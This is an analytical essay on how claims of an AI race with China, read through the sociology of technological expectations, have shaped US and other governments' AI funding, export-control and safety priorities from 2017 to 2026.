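# How Claims of a Technological Race Shape Which AI Risks Get Attention and Funding

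## What race narratives are and how technological promises work

A race narrative is a claim that developing a technology is a contest with a rival, a prize and a deadline, so that delay means defeat. Politicians, company executives and consultants often talk about artificial intelligence (AI) this way, usually as a race between the United States and China. People cite the race when they argue over whether to regulate AI companies, which dangers government laboratories should study, and how much money safety research deserves. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), the field that examines how science, technology and society shape one another, have worked for about thirty years on the broader question of how promises about a technology attract money and change rules before anyone has built it. They call this research the sociology of expectations.

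On 13 September 2026, a reporter in Ireland asked President Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. The day before, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He said the government could "put guardrails" on AI but named none, blamed the warnings on "negative forces" he did not identify, and suggested that winning would help deal with the risks.

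Trump answered a question about safety by talking about China. He also said that the critics were raising "things that won't happen", but he gave no reason for thinking so, and his argument rested on the rivalry with China. A remark at a golf tournament probably changes very little on its own. The sociologists are interested in what follows when many people with budgets and authority accept such a statement and start to plan around it. They developed their account from much less dramatic promises.

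### How a promise turns into an obligation

The usual starting point for studying technological promises is Van Lente's (1993) Dutch doctoral thesis. *Promising technology* followed such promises at three scales: a research project inside the chemical company AKZO, the field of membrane technology, and the worldwide race for high-definition television. Its central claim was that people convert promises into requirements. What a few enthusiasts said could happen becomes, some years later, something other people feel bound to fund and deliver.

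Promises can build a field around even an unglamorous technology, such as synthetic membranes. These thin barriers let some substances through and hold others back, which makes them useful for desalting water, cleaning blood in dialysis or separating gases. Grouping these uses under one name makes them look like a field with a future rather than separate trades. *The Rise of Membrane Technology: From Rhetorics to Social Reality*, published in 1998 by van Lente and his supervisor Arie Rip, analyses how a "social world", meaning a set of people with a shared activity and shared commitments, grew up around that future while the technology was still only a possibility.

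This process is called the promise-requirement cycle. It starts with a vague promise, such as that membranes will transform how industry separates substances. If enough people accept the promise, they have an agenda, which is a list of problems to solve, such as membranes that clog, leak or cost too much. Solving these problems then becomes a requirement. A researcher who wrote in a grant proposal that membranes could do a job now has to show one doing it, a ministry that declared the field important has to fund work in it, and a firm that stays out has to explain why to its shareholders. These obligations arise because people have accepted the promise or know that others have, without anyone giving an order.

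Those who accept the requirement then protect the work by giving it money, a project and a period in which researchers need not turn a profit or beat the existing technology. Borup and Konrad (2004) write in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* that the gap between what is promised and what is delivered, in time and in content, is small in ordinary shopping but can be enormous in research. Each round of promise, requirement and protected work may narrow the gap, though they add that this does not always happen.

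When the period of protection ends, researchers have to show results. According to Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, these can be far from what they promised as long as they convince funders to pay for another round. Audétat also describes cases that don't fit this model. Some promises are abandoned even though they bring results, because venture capitalists find them dull or because they threaten an existing business. Others keep their funding without bringing any of the promised breakthroughs, as if the promise-makers could postpone delivering indefinitely. Audétat concludes from these cases that finance is "to some extent the master of the game", and that a promise also gains strength from popularity. This popularity can come from the public's fear of a technology as well as its delight, since both can hold investors' attention.

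Joly, in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, explains why people accept some promises and ignore others by distinguishing legitimacy, their reasons for giving up other options in favour of the promise, from credibility, their reasons for thinking it will work. Credibility depends mostly on specialists, and a promise seldom survives if the core group of researchers in its field will not back it. Hirsch-Kreinsen's (2023) study of AI in Germany since the 1970s, *Artificial intelligence*, similarly argues that a promise has to connect with current research in a way outsiders can follow, or they dismiss it as a pipe dream.

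Legitimacy depends more on rhetoric. Joly quotes a US Undersecretary of Commerce who argued in 2004 that halting nanotechnology would be unethical because it might feed the hungry and cure the blind. The speaker turned a possible benefit into a duty and left sceptics to justify any delay. Joly lists urgency as another common device, usually based on foreign competition. The argument is that the technology rewards early entrants, latecomers will find no place, and a Europe outside the race will not be able to afford its social model. Joly was writing about biotechnology and nanotechnology, but similar arguments appear in European debates about AI.

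### Promises that help to make themselves true

STS scholars call a statement performative when it helps to bring about what it describes. The classic example, which Joly takes from the sociologist Robert Merton, is a bank run. A rumour that a sound bank is about to fail leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Expectations can also help a technology succeed. If engineers, investors and regulators all expect one design to prevail, they train people in it, write standards for it and build products that depend on it, and after some years it really is the better choice. Economists call the underlying effect increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Meanwhile, the alternatives are neglected. Joly's example is agricultural research, where heavy commitment to genetically modified plants shut out ecological farming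 methods that might also have had a large effect.

What people say about a technology's future changes what others do now, and few scholars in the field doubt this. A stronger claim, that forecasts change behavior in ways that make them come true, often fails. Brown and Michael (2003) point out in *A Sociology of Expectations* that enthusiasts have announced many futures that never arrived, because materials did not behave as expected or the public was unimpressed. A race narrative can have both effects. A minister who believes in the race may cut a safety budget whether or not any race exists, and a foreign government that hears the minister's speeches may start racing, which would make the minister's belief come true.

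Some beliefs about technology are more basic than any single promise. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared vision, backed by institutions, of a desirable future that a technology is meant to deliver. Their *Containing the Atom* (2009) compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American authorities presented the state as the responsible regulator of a potentially runaway technology that needed "containment". The South Korean state pursued "atoms for development", treating the reactor as a means of national growth. The two countries reacted very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the anti-nuclear movement.

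Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy* describes these imaginaries as "imagined forms of social life and social order", which covers more than forecasts about machines. The concept explains why the same promise or accident is received differently from one country to the next, which the promise-requirement cycle does not. Both visions in the nuclear study also appear in American discussion of AI. ABC News reported that on the day Trump spoke, House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", which is close to the old language of containment, and also wanted the country not to "lose our edge" to China.

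### Why insiders and outsiders believe differently

Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, brought together scattered studies of technological expectations, which they defined as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". One of their general findings is that different groups expect different things of the same technology at the same time.

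The best-known account of the pattern is the certainty trough, which the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described in his study of nuclear missile guidance. People inside the laboratory have considerable doubts because they know how the results were produced. People a little further away, who use the results or have a stake in them, doubt least. Doubt rises again among critics and competitors, who are further still from the laboratory, for moral, political or commercial reasons. Brown and Michael tested the idea on xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people, through interviews with researchers, surgeons and officials and focus groups with the public. It held up reasonably well, but the same scientists who were cautious as researchers made confident claims as entrepreneurs. Brown and Michael interpret this as switching between two roles, which the scientists need not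 have felt as a contradiction. They also note that founders can gain immediately from a rising share price, while investors, patients and governments bear most of the losses if the promise later fails.

Their interviews suggest why old disappointments do so little to discredit new promises. By the time of the study, almost everyone agreed that the hopes for animal organs had been too high. People close to the research took this as a general lesson and were also wary of stem cells, then the newer hope. People further away, including some who might one day use the treatments, thought that stem cells were simply different. In *Expectations and expertise in artificial intelligence*, Galanos found something comparable over a longer period, using documents from the 1960s onwards and interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain. In that account, hype about AI moved from one social group to another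 instead of simply rising and crashing, as it does in the well-known chart sold by the consultancy Gartner.

Insiders are not always the better judges. Dandurand, Claveau and colleagues (2020) spent 18 months observing an AI project at a humanitarian organisation. In *Social Dynamics of Expectations and Expertise*, they stress that engineers know the technology but often know little about the places where others will use it. So a machine-learning researcher may be right about what next year's model can do but quite wrong about how it will affect hospitals or the balance of power with China.

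Dandurand and colleagues also use Kornelia Konrad's distinction between what a person expects and what that person thinks everybody else expects. They give the example of humanitarian workers who consider machine learning a waste of scarce money but readily admit that most of their colleagues expect great things of it. Such collective expectations can influence people who do not share them. An official who privately doubts that there is an AI race still has to deal with a legislature, a press and an allied government that believe in one, and may fund the race for that reason.

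### What a race adds to a promise

An ordinary technological promise has a maker, a benefit and an unspecified future time when the benefit will arrive. A race narrative adds four more parts, though speakers often leave one or two of them vague.

A race narrative adds a rival to a technological promise, which makes the promise harder to reject. Someone who doubts an ordinary promise can wait and see, losing only a few years if it proves true. If a rival might get there first, the same doubt could endanger the doubter's own side. The narrative also removes the option of not building the technology, leaving only the question of who will build it. Outsiders find claims about the rival hard to check because the evidence lies in foreign companies and secret programmes. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard, who had left Germany, warned that others had to develop an atomic bomb before the Nazi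 regime did. It is difficult to imagine anyone pressing for such a weapon so early for its benefits alone.

The size of the prize determines how much a country should be willing to spend or risk to win it. People promoting new technologies have long exaggerated the prize, as the Undersecretary's list for nanotechnology shows, but each item on a list can at least be questioned. "Whoever wins AI wins" doesn't say what the prize is, so listeners can imagine one as large as the argument requires.

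The deadline makes delay count as defeat. It also interferes with the one check built into the promise-requirement cycle, in which funders ask at the end of each round what they have received. If the decisive period is always now, funders have to commit to the next round before they can judge the last.

In a race narrative, the emergency ends at the finish line. In the high-definition television contest, the finish line was fairly concrete. It was a broadcasting standard that manufacturers would have to follow once a country had adopted it. With AI, speakers variously mean the first machine to match human experts, the largest share of the world market, or a permanent military advantage, and many do not specify. Without a finish line, there is no date after which caution becomes acceptable again, so the pressure to hurry continues, much like those promises in Audétat's account whose makers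 never quite have to deliver.

A little arithmetic shows how the parts work together. Suppose a pause would lower the probability of some AI catastrophe by *r*, and the catastrophe would do harm *H*. Suppose the pause would also lower the probability of winning the race by *d*, and winning is worth *V*. The pause is worthwhile if

*r* × *H* > *d* × *V*.

Without a rival, *d* is zero, so almost any reduction in risk justifies waiting. A rival makes *d* positive, and a near deadline makes it large. If the prize is unlimited, *V* is so large that even a tiny *d* is enough to justify not waiting. Trump's answer addressed both sides of the inequality, since saying the feared events "won't happen" sets the left side to zero.

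The argument is weakest where the inequality assumes that the winner collects the prize whatever happens to safety. If an AI system that its makers cannot control would cost them the prize, then the value of racing is *p* × *s* × *V*, where *p* is the chance of winning and *s* the chance that the winner stays in control. If, to use invented numbers, racing flat out gives a 60% chance of winning and an 80% chance of keeping control, it is worth 48% of *V*. If pausing gives 50% and 98%, it is worth 49% of *V*. Pausing is then slightly better for any value of *V*, because the size of the prize cancels. This simplified model gives no weight to what a victorious rival would do, which is what many people fear, but it shows that a larger prize is a reason for speed only if the winner can expect to keep it. The case for racing therefore depends largely on whether the danger in question would cost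 the winner the prize.

### The dangers in competition

Loss-of-control risk is the risk that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and that nobody can correct them. Johnson's wish that AI should not "run away" points to this risk, which is the danger in the arithmetic above that can harm a winner as easily as a loser. Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. Present harms are those already occurring, such as discrimination, surveillance, deception and lost work. In the week before Trump's remark, Barack Obama urged fellow Democrats to campaign on protecting children from AI and on what to do about job displacement. Some of those job losses have not happened yet, so the category has no sharp boundary.

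The risk that a rival gets ahead also belongs on the list, since officials weigh it against the others. Unlike the others, it doesn't depend on a fault in an AI system or a crime by a user, because the harm would come from a foreign state having a system that works perfectly. Testing, limits on release and slower development could plausibly reduce the other risks, but each may look like a concession to the rival.

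If the sociologists are right that an accepted story shapes what people work on, we would expect officials who believe in the race to neglect some risks more than others. Misuse would probably get the most attention, because a foreign hacker or weapons-maker fits easily into a story about adversaries, and a government can test for misuse without asking anyone to slow down. Loss of control would probably get less, particularly where the proposed remedy is slowing development. Present harms would mostly be ignored, since a biased hiring system has no obvious bearing on who wins. Other theories make some of the same predictions. For example, governments might focus on misuse simply because security agencies already know how to think about it.

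### Three explanations of the same events

Suppose that talk of an AI race increases in a country over the same years that its government relaxes AI rules and shifts money from safety to development. This pattern has at least three possible explanations.

One explanation is that the story changes how officials act, because they come to believe in the race or to believe that everyone else does. The sociology of expectations favours this explanation. Joly and Le Renard (2021) describe promises as devices that make a new technology appear necessary and coordinate the many people who then commit to it. Hirsch-Kreinsen applies the idea to AI and argues that renewed promises carried the field through its booms and slumps. He disputes the common view that faster computers and more data explain them, though he grants that the technical advances were centrally important. If this explanation is correct,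 policy should change after the story takes hold, and should differ between countries that have similar interests but tell different stories.

Another possibility is that the race story is a cover for other aims. On this view, companies want fewer rules and more public money, politicians want investment, and both would pursue these aims with other arguments if the race story did not exist. Audétat's remark about finance points in this direction, and the early gains that Brown and Michael say promoters make would give them a motive. Promoters need not be lying, since people can sincerely believe a story that benefits them. Evidence for this explanation would be a position that stays the same while the reasons given for it change, as when a firm opposes a rule one year because it burdens start-ups and the next because it helps China.

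Race talk may also accurately describe a real rivalry. Governments do compete, and some technologies do confer military power, so an official can notice this without being misled by a narrative. If this explanation is right, race talk should grow as the rival's laboratories close the gap and subside when good evidence shows them falling behind.

These are hard to tell apart, as an older case shows. Ulrike Felt, in a study recounted by Audétat, compared how the press in four countries covered the discovery of high-temperature superconductors from 1987 to 1989. These materials carry current without resistance at higher temperatures than scientists had thought possible. One of the key discoveries came from a laboratory in Zurich, yet newspapers in Switzerland, Germany and Austria kept largely to technical details, while American newspapers wrote about dream technologies and competition with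 Japan. Felt attributed the difference partly to money, because American universities knew that their funding depended on broad public support and European universities felt no such need. The physics was the same everywhere, which counts against the idea that race stories simply report events. That evidence is not conclusive, because the United States may have had more reason than Austria to worry about Japanese industry. Felt also found that scientists used the publicity to press funding agencies, which suggests that the race story had effects as well as motives behind it.

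Szilard's warning also had mixed causes. According to Audétat, he had read an H. G. Wells novel that imagined atomic bombs, and it encouraged him to continue his work. He was also responding to a real threat from Nazi Germany. Most race talk about AI probably combines the explanations too, and only evidence can show how much each contributes in a given case. The mix matters because the remedies differ. Where the story moves officials, better information about the rival could change policy. Where the story is cover for other interests, better information will change very little, and disclosure rules, lobbying law and public money that does not depend on the companies would be more useful. Where the rivalry is real, one government acting alone may be unable to do much about it, and the remedy is an agreement that both sides can check.

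## How firms and governments came to describe AI as a race with China

The American claim that AI is a race with China dates fairly clearly from 20 July 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Over the next eight years, company executives, a national commission and advisers to two presidents cited China's ambitions, usually while asking for money, lighter rules, limits on sales to China or, later, permission to sell more abroad. What they asked for and what they got is some of the best evidence on whether the race claim influenced policy or served as cover for other aims.

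### The Chinese plan and its American readers

The plan contains most elements of a race narrative. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the planners call AI "a new focus of international competition" and want China to build a "first-mover advantage". China should keep up with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The planners also admit that China lags in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and they want a system for assessing and controlling AI security by 2025.

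The rivals in the Chinese plan are "the world's major developed countries", which the planners believed had already made AI a national strategy. Chinese officials thus used foreign governments' actions to justify their plan, which Americans soon cited to justify new programmes.

The specialists who translated the plan reacted fairly calmly. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) treated it as part of worldwide excitement about AI, which in China included flashy conferences and metro adverts for AI language lessons. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, called the 2030 goal "attention-grabbing" and pointed out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily well before the government set any targets. They described the bureaucracy as only then "lurching into motion".

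Booz Allen, a consultancy and defence contractor, and the Washington think tank CSIS published a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* describing a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. This example comes from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which rests largely on *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim. The paper traces how technology companies used the race claim to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. It relies mainly on what executives and lobbyists said in public and what they wanted at the time. Such evidence can show convincingly that companies used the claim, but it is less able to show whether officials would have decided differently without it.

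### Two early requests

Also in 2017, Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, seems to have used the Chinese threat to ask for public funding. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises a *New Yorker* report that he told American intelligence officials China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can match people at most intellectual work. Altman wanted billions of dollars so that OpenAI could keep pace. When officials asked for evidence, he reportedly answered "I've heard things" and promised proof, which he never provided. The officials looked for such a project and found no sign of one, and one concluded that the story was a "sales pitch".

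According to Kanchwala, Altman talked about national competition to officials and about international coordination to people worried about safety. Someone at OpenAI also reportedly proposed letting countries such as China and Russia bid against each other for its technology, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that China must not develop advanced AI first. The pitch about national competition did not persuade people whose job was to know what China was doing, but most later audiences had no comparable way to check it.

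The next well-known use of the race argument was defensive. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data on millions of the site's users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him what kinds of regulation would not help. VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook's biggest problems* reports that Zuckerberg accepted that companies should get special consent for face recognition, but said Americans had to be able to innovate in that area "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier, according to Transformer, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square in a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government.

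Congress passed no general privacy law in the years after the hearing, but it had also failed to pass one for years before, so Zuckerberg's remark probably made little difference. But he showed other executives a way to answer questions about harm to users by talking about a foreign rival.

### The commission of 2021

Both men were asking on behalf of one company, but the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) gave the claim official standing. Congress created the commission in a 2018 defence bill, and members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it. NSCAI's *Final Report* lists fifteen commissioners, including Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google, whose companies sell computing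 services to the government.

The commissioners wrote that "we must win the AI competition" with China. They also wrote that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon", a more careful claim than Booz Allen and CSIS had made. That claim leaves out the Moon landing, the one event that made it clear to everybody that the space race was over. In the report's opening *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work admitted that much remained to be learned about AI.

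The commissioners were less cautious about what the country should do. They asked for more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on the machines that make advanced chips. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* quoted Schmidt as saying, "To win in AI, we need more money, more talent, stronger leadership," and added that the commissioners now had to sell their ideas to decision makers. This is an example of the promise-requirement cycle. The commissioners had turned a possible Chinese lead into a list of tasks, and an official who declined to fund one could expect to be asked why.

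Some security analysts were enthusiastic about the report. The day it came out, CNAS's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) called it the "opening salvo" of an overdue national strategy for technology as a whole.

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the equipment and technical support needed to make them. Earlier restrictions had applied to particular firms, but these covered the computing power behind the most advanced AI, which *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes as a decisive shift. Transformer, drawing on reporting by *WIRED*, traces much of the work on the restrictions to a small group who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had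 served on the commission and had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. The commission may therefore have influenced policy as much through the people it brought into government as through its arguments.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, in 2021 and 2022, an official effort to prevent the misuse of advanced AI in general "morphed into a focus on China in particular". Officials came to see China as a state that might both misuse AI and gain a lasting advantage by reaching AGI first. If that account is right, the race claim affected which risk officials worked on as well as how they described it.

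By 2023 both companies and senators were speaking in these terms. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, finds a theme it calls AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technologies that promote the country's values and interests. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked senators for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, wanted AI that strengthened open societies and democracy. Coons was not obviously trying to help a company, but a senator who sees American AI as the democratic kind will find it harder to treat the firms that build it as the problem.

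### Two essays and a finish line

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led many people in Washington to think AGI was close. According to Transformer, three ideas spread among officials: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Together these ideas defined what winning the race would mean, which the commission had not done. In 2024 two widely read essays set out the reasoning for the public.

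Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually recognise the importance of AGI. He called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. The fund, which critics find suspicious, is weak evidence about his motives, since someone who sincerely expected such a build-out would also buy those shares.

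Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* recommended an "entente strategy", an idea he credited to a draft from the research organisation RAND. A group of democracies would scale up AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits in return for moving toward democracy, and countries that refused would face a superior military. Amodei later called for pacing, in September 2026.

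Neither essay can have caused the chip controls, which were already two years old. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) records that the administration tightened them in December 2024 and in early 2025 added the AI Diffusion Framework, which required buyers in many more countries to obtain licences. The essays are more useful as a record of reasons that officials had mostly given only in private. In January 2025 Axios reporters described their background talks with Biden's senior staff, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). The officials had concerns about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but the reporters wrote that in private they were "unusually blunt" about judging every move by whether it kept China from winning, and "basically said" that "nothing else matters".

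### The submission and the Action Plan

The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts, took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI, on the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose quality startled American investors. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that DeepSeek's success showed Trump had been right to revoke the order. The Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, so R1 cannot have been the reason for it.

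In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its comments on a planned AI strategy. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in them, with at least one in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited competition with China as the reason to build data centres faster, increase government use of AI and loosen copyright limits on training data. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes a broader change, in which companies that had once used the arms race to argue against regulation were now also using it to seek state support. In 2018, by contrast, Zuckerberg had mainly wanted the government to leave a technology alone.

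Politicians in both parties readily described AI as a race with China. At a Senate hearing in May 2025 called "Winning the AI Race", the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which collects these remarks, also cites Biden's farewell address, in which he warned of new threats from AI and insisted that America, not China, must lead.

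The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan's first line described the United States as being in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, building AI infrastructure faster, discouraging state regulation, buying more AI for the government, especially the military, and spreading American technology abroad. It met two of OpenAI's requests, faster building and more government use, but did not address copyright.

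The timing suggests that OpenAI and the government influenced each other, rather than that OpenAI wrote government policy. Trump had ordered the plan in January as a way to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", so OpenAI was replying to a government that had already made dominance its theme. A company in that position would mention China often whether or not it expected to change anyone's mind.

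*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes the plan as a move away from a market-driven approach and toward state influence over every layer of the technology, from chips to applications, mostly in the name of the race. On that reading, American policy moved closer to China's. The plan's wording also had effects abroad. Samm Sacks, a China specialist (not the White House adviser), was in Shanghai when the plan appeared. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

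### The believers and their funders

Many of the people who made these claims probably believed them. The Chinese government had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and someone who expects AI to decide military power has good reason to care which governments have it. The Axios report is useful evidence of sincerity because Biden's staff apparently stressed the race more in private than in public, and they should have done the opposite if it were only a cover story. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because background talks with reporters are still a kind of public relations, particularly in the last days of an administration.

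Believing in the race does not commit anyone to favoring speed. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, treats the contest between the superpowers as real, along with another between a handful of companies, and worries that nobody effectively regulates either. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for chip controls and also for a slowdown that would affect his own company. Anthropic stands to gain from the controls, since it sells no chips and competes with Chinese AI companies. Because Amodei's beliefs and Anthropic's commercial interests both favor controls, it is hard to tell which explains his support for them.

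*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly judges that some promoters probably believe their own story, while others may be deliberately inflating the threat. It compares technology lobbyists to groups in earlier rivalries that had privileged information and a stake in tough policies, and that exaggerated foreign dangers.

Funding for the claim comes from several sources, including people whose main concern is AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and focused on catastrophic risks, funded both CSET and RAND. It also funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies under Biden. It once granted $30 million to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the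 main funder of Transformer, which discloses this, and funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. So one foundation has funded both think tanks that shaped the case for chip controls and one of the most detailed critiques of that case. The article is somewhat more credible because it criticises its own funder's network, though its author and editor are also two of the four people who wrote the paper behind it.

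The Trump administration has ties to a different set of investors. David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, came from Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to an inauguration fund that raised $239 million. Each gift was less than half a percent of the total, which looks more like an effort to stay on good terms than payment for a policy. The appointments probably matter more, because these officials already had firm views on what would count as winning.

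### The same story in four countries

American firms and their funders cannot be the whole explanation, because governments elsewhere told a similar story. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) compared the official AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They collected fourteen documents, most of them published between 2017 and 2020, including the Chinese plan, a Pentagon strategy, a speech by President Macron and Germany's high-tech strategy. They read the documents closely without regard to country, grouped the recurring themes, and worked out how the themes formed an argument.

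All four governments made the same argument. They described AI as inevitable, whether as an unprecedented revolution or as the latest in a line of great inventions. They said international competition made AI necessary, because a country that fell behind would lose its prosperity and security, and that each country needed leadership because the outcome was still uncertain. German officials wrote that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". The Pentagon warned that failing to adopt AI would erode cohesion among allies. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that the argument is inconsistent, because leaders have little to decide if nobody can stop AI. The argument is still politically convenient, because it presents AI as something a country must adopt and needs its politicians to manage.

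The governments used this argument to promise quite different futures. The German strategy promised ethical AI for manufacturing, under the label "AI made in Germany". Macron offered a humanist project centred on health and the environment. Trump's first administration promised to empower the American worker by removing barriers to business. Chinese planners wanted systems that could monitor infrastructure and public sentiment and help maintain "social stability". Each government then backed its own version with money and rules. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that this may lock the countries into these paths, since leaders come under pressure to deliver what they have publicly promised.

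Their reading shows convincingly that the strategies used similar rhetoric for different visions. The evidence that the rhetoric caused the spending is weaker, because they did not compare budgets before and after the strategies or ask what each country would have done without a race to cite. Their claim that the strategies are performative therefore rests mostly on theory. Bareis's later dissertation, *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race* (2025), calls policy makers "epic storytellers" who are both "victims and perpetrators" of the hype. This helps explain why searches for a single originator of the race claim tend to fail. Officials repeated a story they had heard from industry and from each other, and gave it an authority that industry alone could not.

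### One claim and two export policies

An argument that could support four national visions might also support opposite policies within one country. American rules on exporting chips are the clearest example.

The Biden administration used the race with China to justify restricting chip exports. It reasoned that AI depends on advanced chips, that American allies make the best ones, and that keeping them from China would slow Chinese progress. It introduced export controls in 2022, closed loopholes in 2023 and 2024, and extended licensing requirements to many more countries at the start of 2025.

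Under Trump, officials used the race to argue for selling American technology abroad. David Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", and argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to build its own. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology. In May 2025 the administration withdrew the Diffusion Framework, and Trump toured the Middle East signing large chip deals. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) describes a shift from containing China to building a bloc around American technology. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

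The reversal was only partial. In the same month as the Gulf deals, the administration moved against the use of Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world. In April 2025 it had also begun to require licences for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* notes that Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge on its inventory as a result. By July the government had said it would grant the licences.

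The claim that America must beat China cannot by itself have determined whether the government restricted or exported chips, because it was equally prominent under both presidents. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, pointed out that the existing controls were weak and that the White House could tighten them further once it took the possibility of an AI arms race more seriously. But the Trump White House loosened the controls while talking constantly about the race.

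One explanation is that the two governments believed in different races. If the race is to build AGI, and the first country to do so gains lasting dominance, then every chip sold to China helps it get there. If the race is for market share, every chip that China buys from Huawei is a lost sale and a step toward a rival standard. Transformer reports that Krishnan dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as a harmful distraction that events had disproved. On this view, beliefs about how soon AGI would arrive did drive policy, and the shared talk of beating China hid the disagreement.

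Another explanation is commercial. Nvidia wanted to sell chips under both presidents, and the trade association for companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also opposed stricter controls. Under Trump, the companies found officials who agreed with them. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that American technology companies had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls and were looking abroad for growth. It adds a third possible explanation, that the facts had changed, because the restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as contained it. An official with no ties to Nvidia might reasonably have concluded that the policy was failing.

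The evidence does not settle which of these explanations is right, but they do not fit the two administrations equally well. Biden's officials imposed controls that cost a powerful American company a good deal of money, and they talked about China more bluntly in private than in public. Belief seems to explain much of their policy. Trump's officials mostly moved toward what chip companies had been asking for, and their reversal on the H20 chip within about three months looks more like bargaining than a settled view of AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* interprets the loosening of controls as a sign that the government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

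In both periods, claiming a race with China helped people win support for their proposals. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks told Transformer. The claim still affects which policies are adopted, because it is easier to use for some proposals than others. People who wanted to restrict chips and people who wanted to sell them could both present their plans as the way to win, as could contractors who wanted military work and companies that wanted data centres. It is much harder to make that case for slowing down every developer or for spending money to address discrimination by hiring software.

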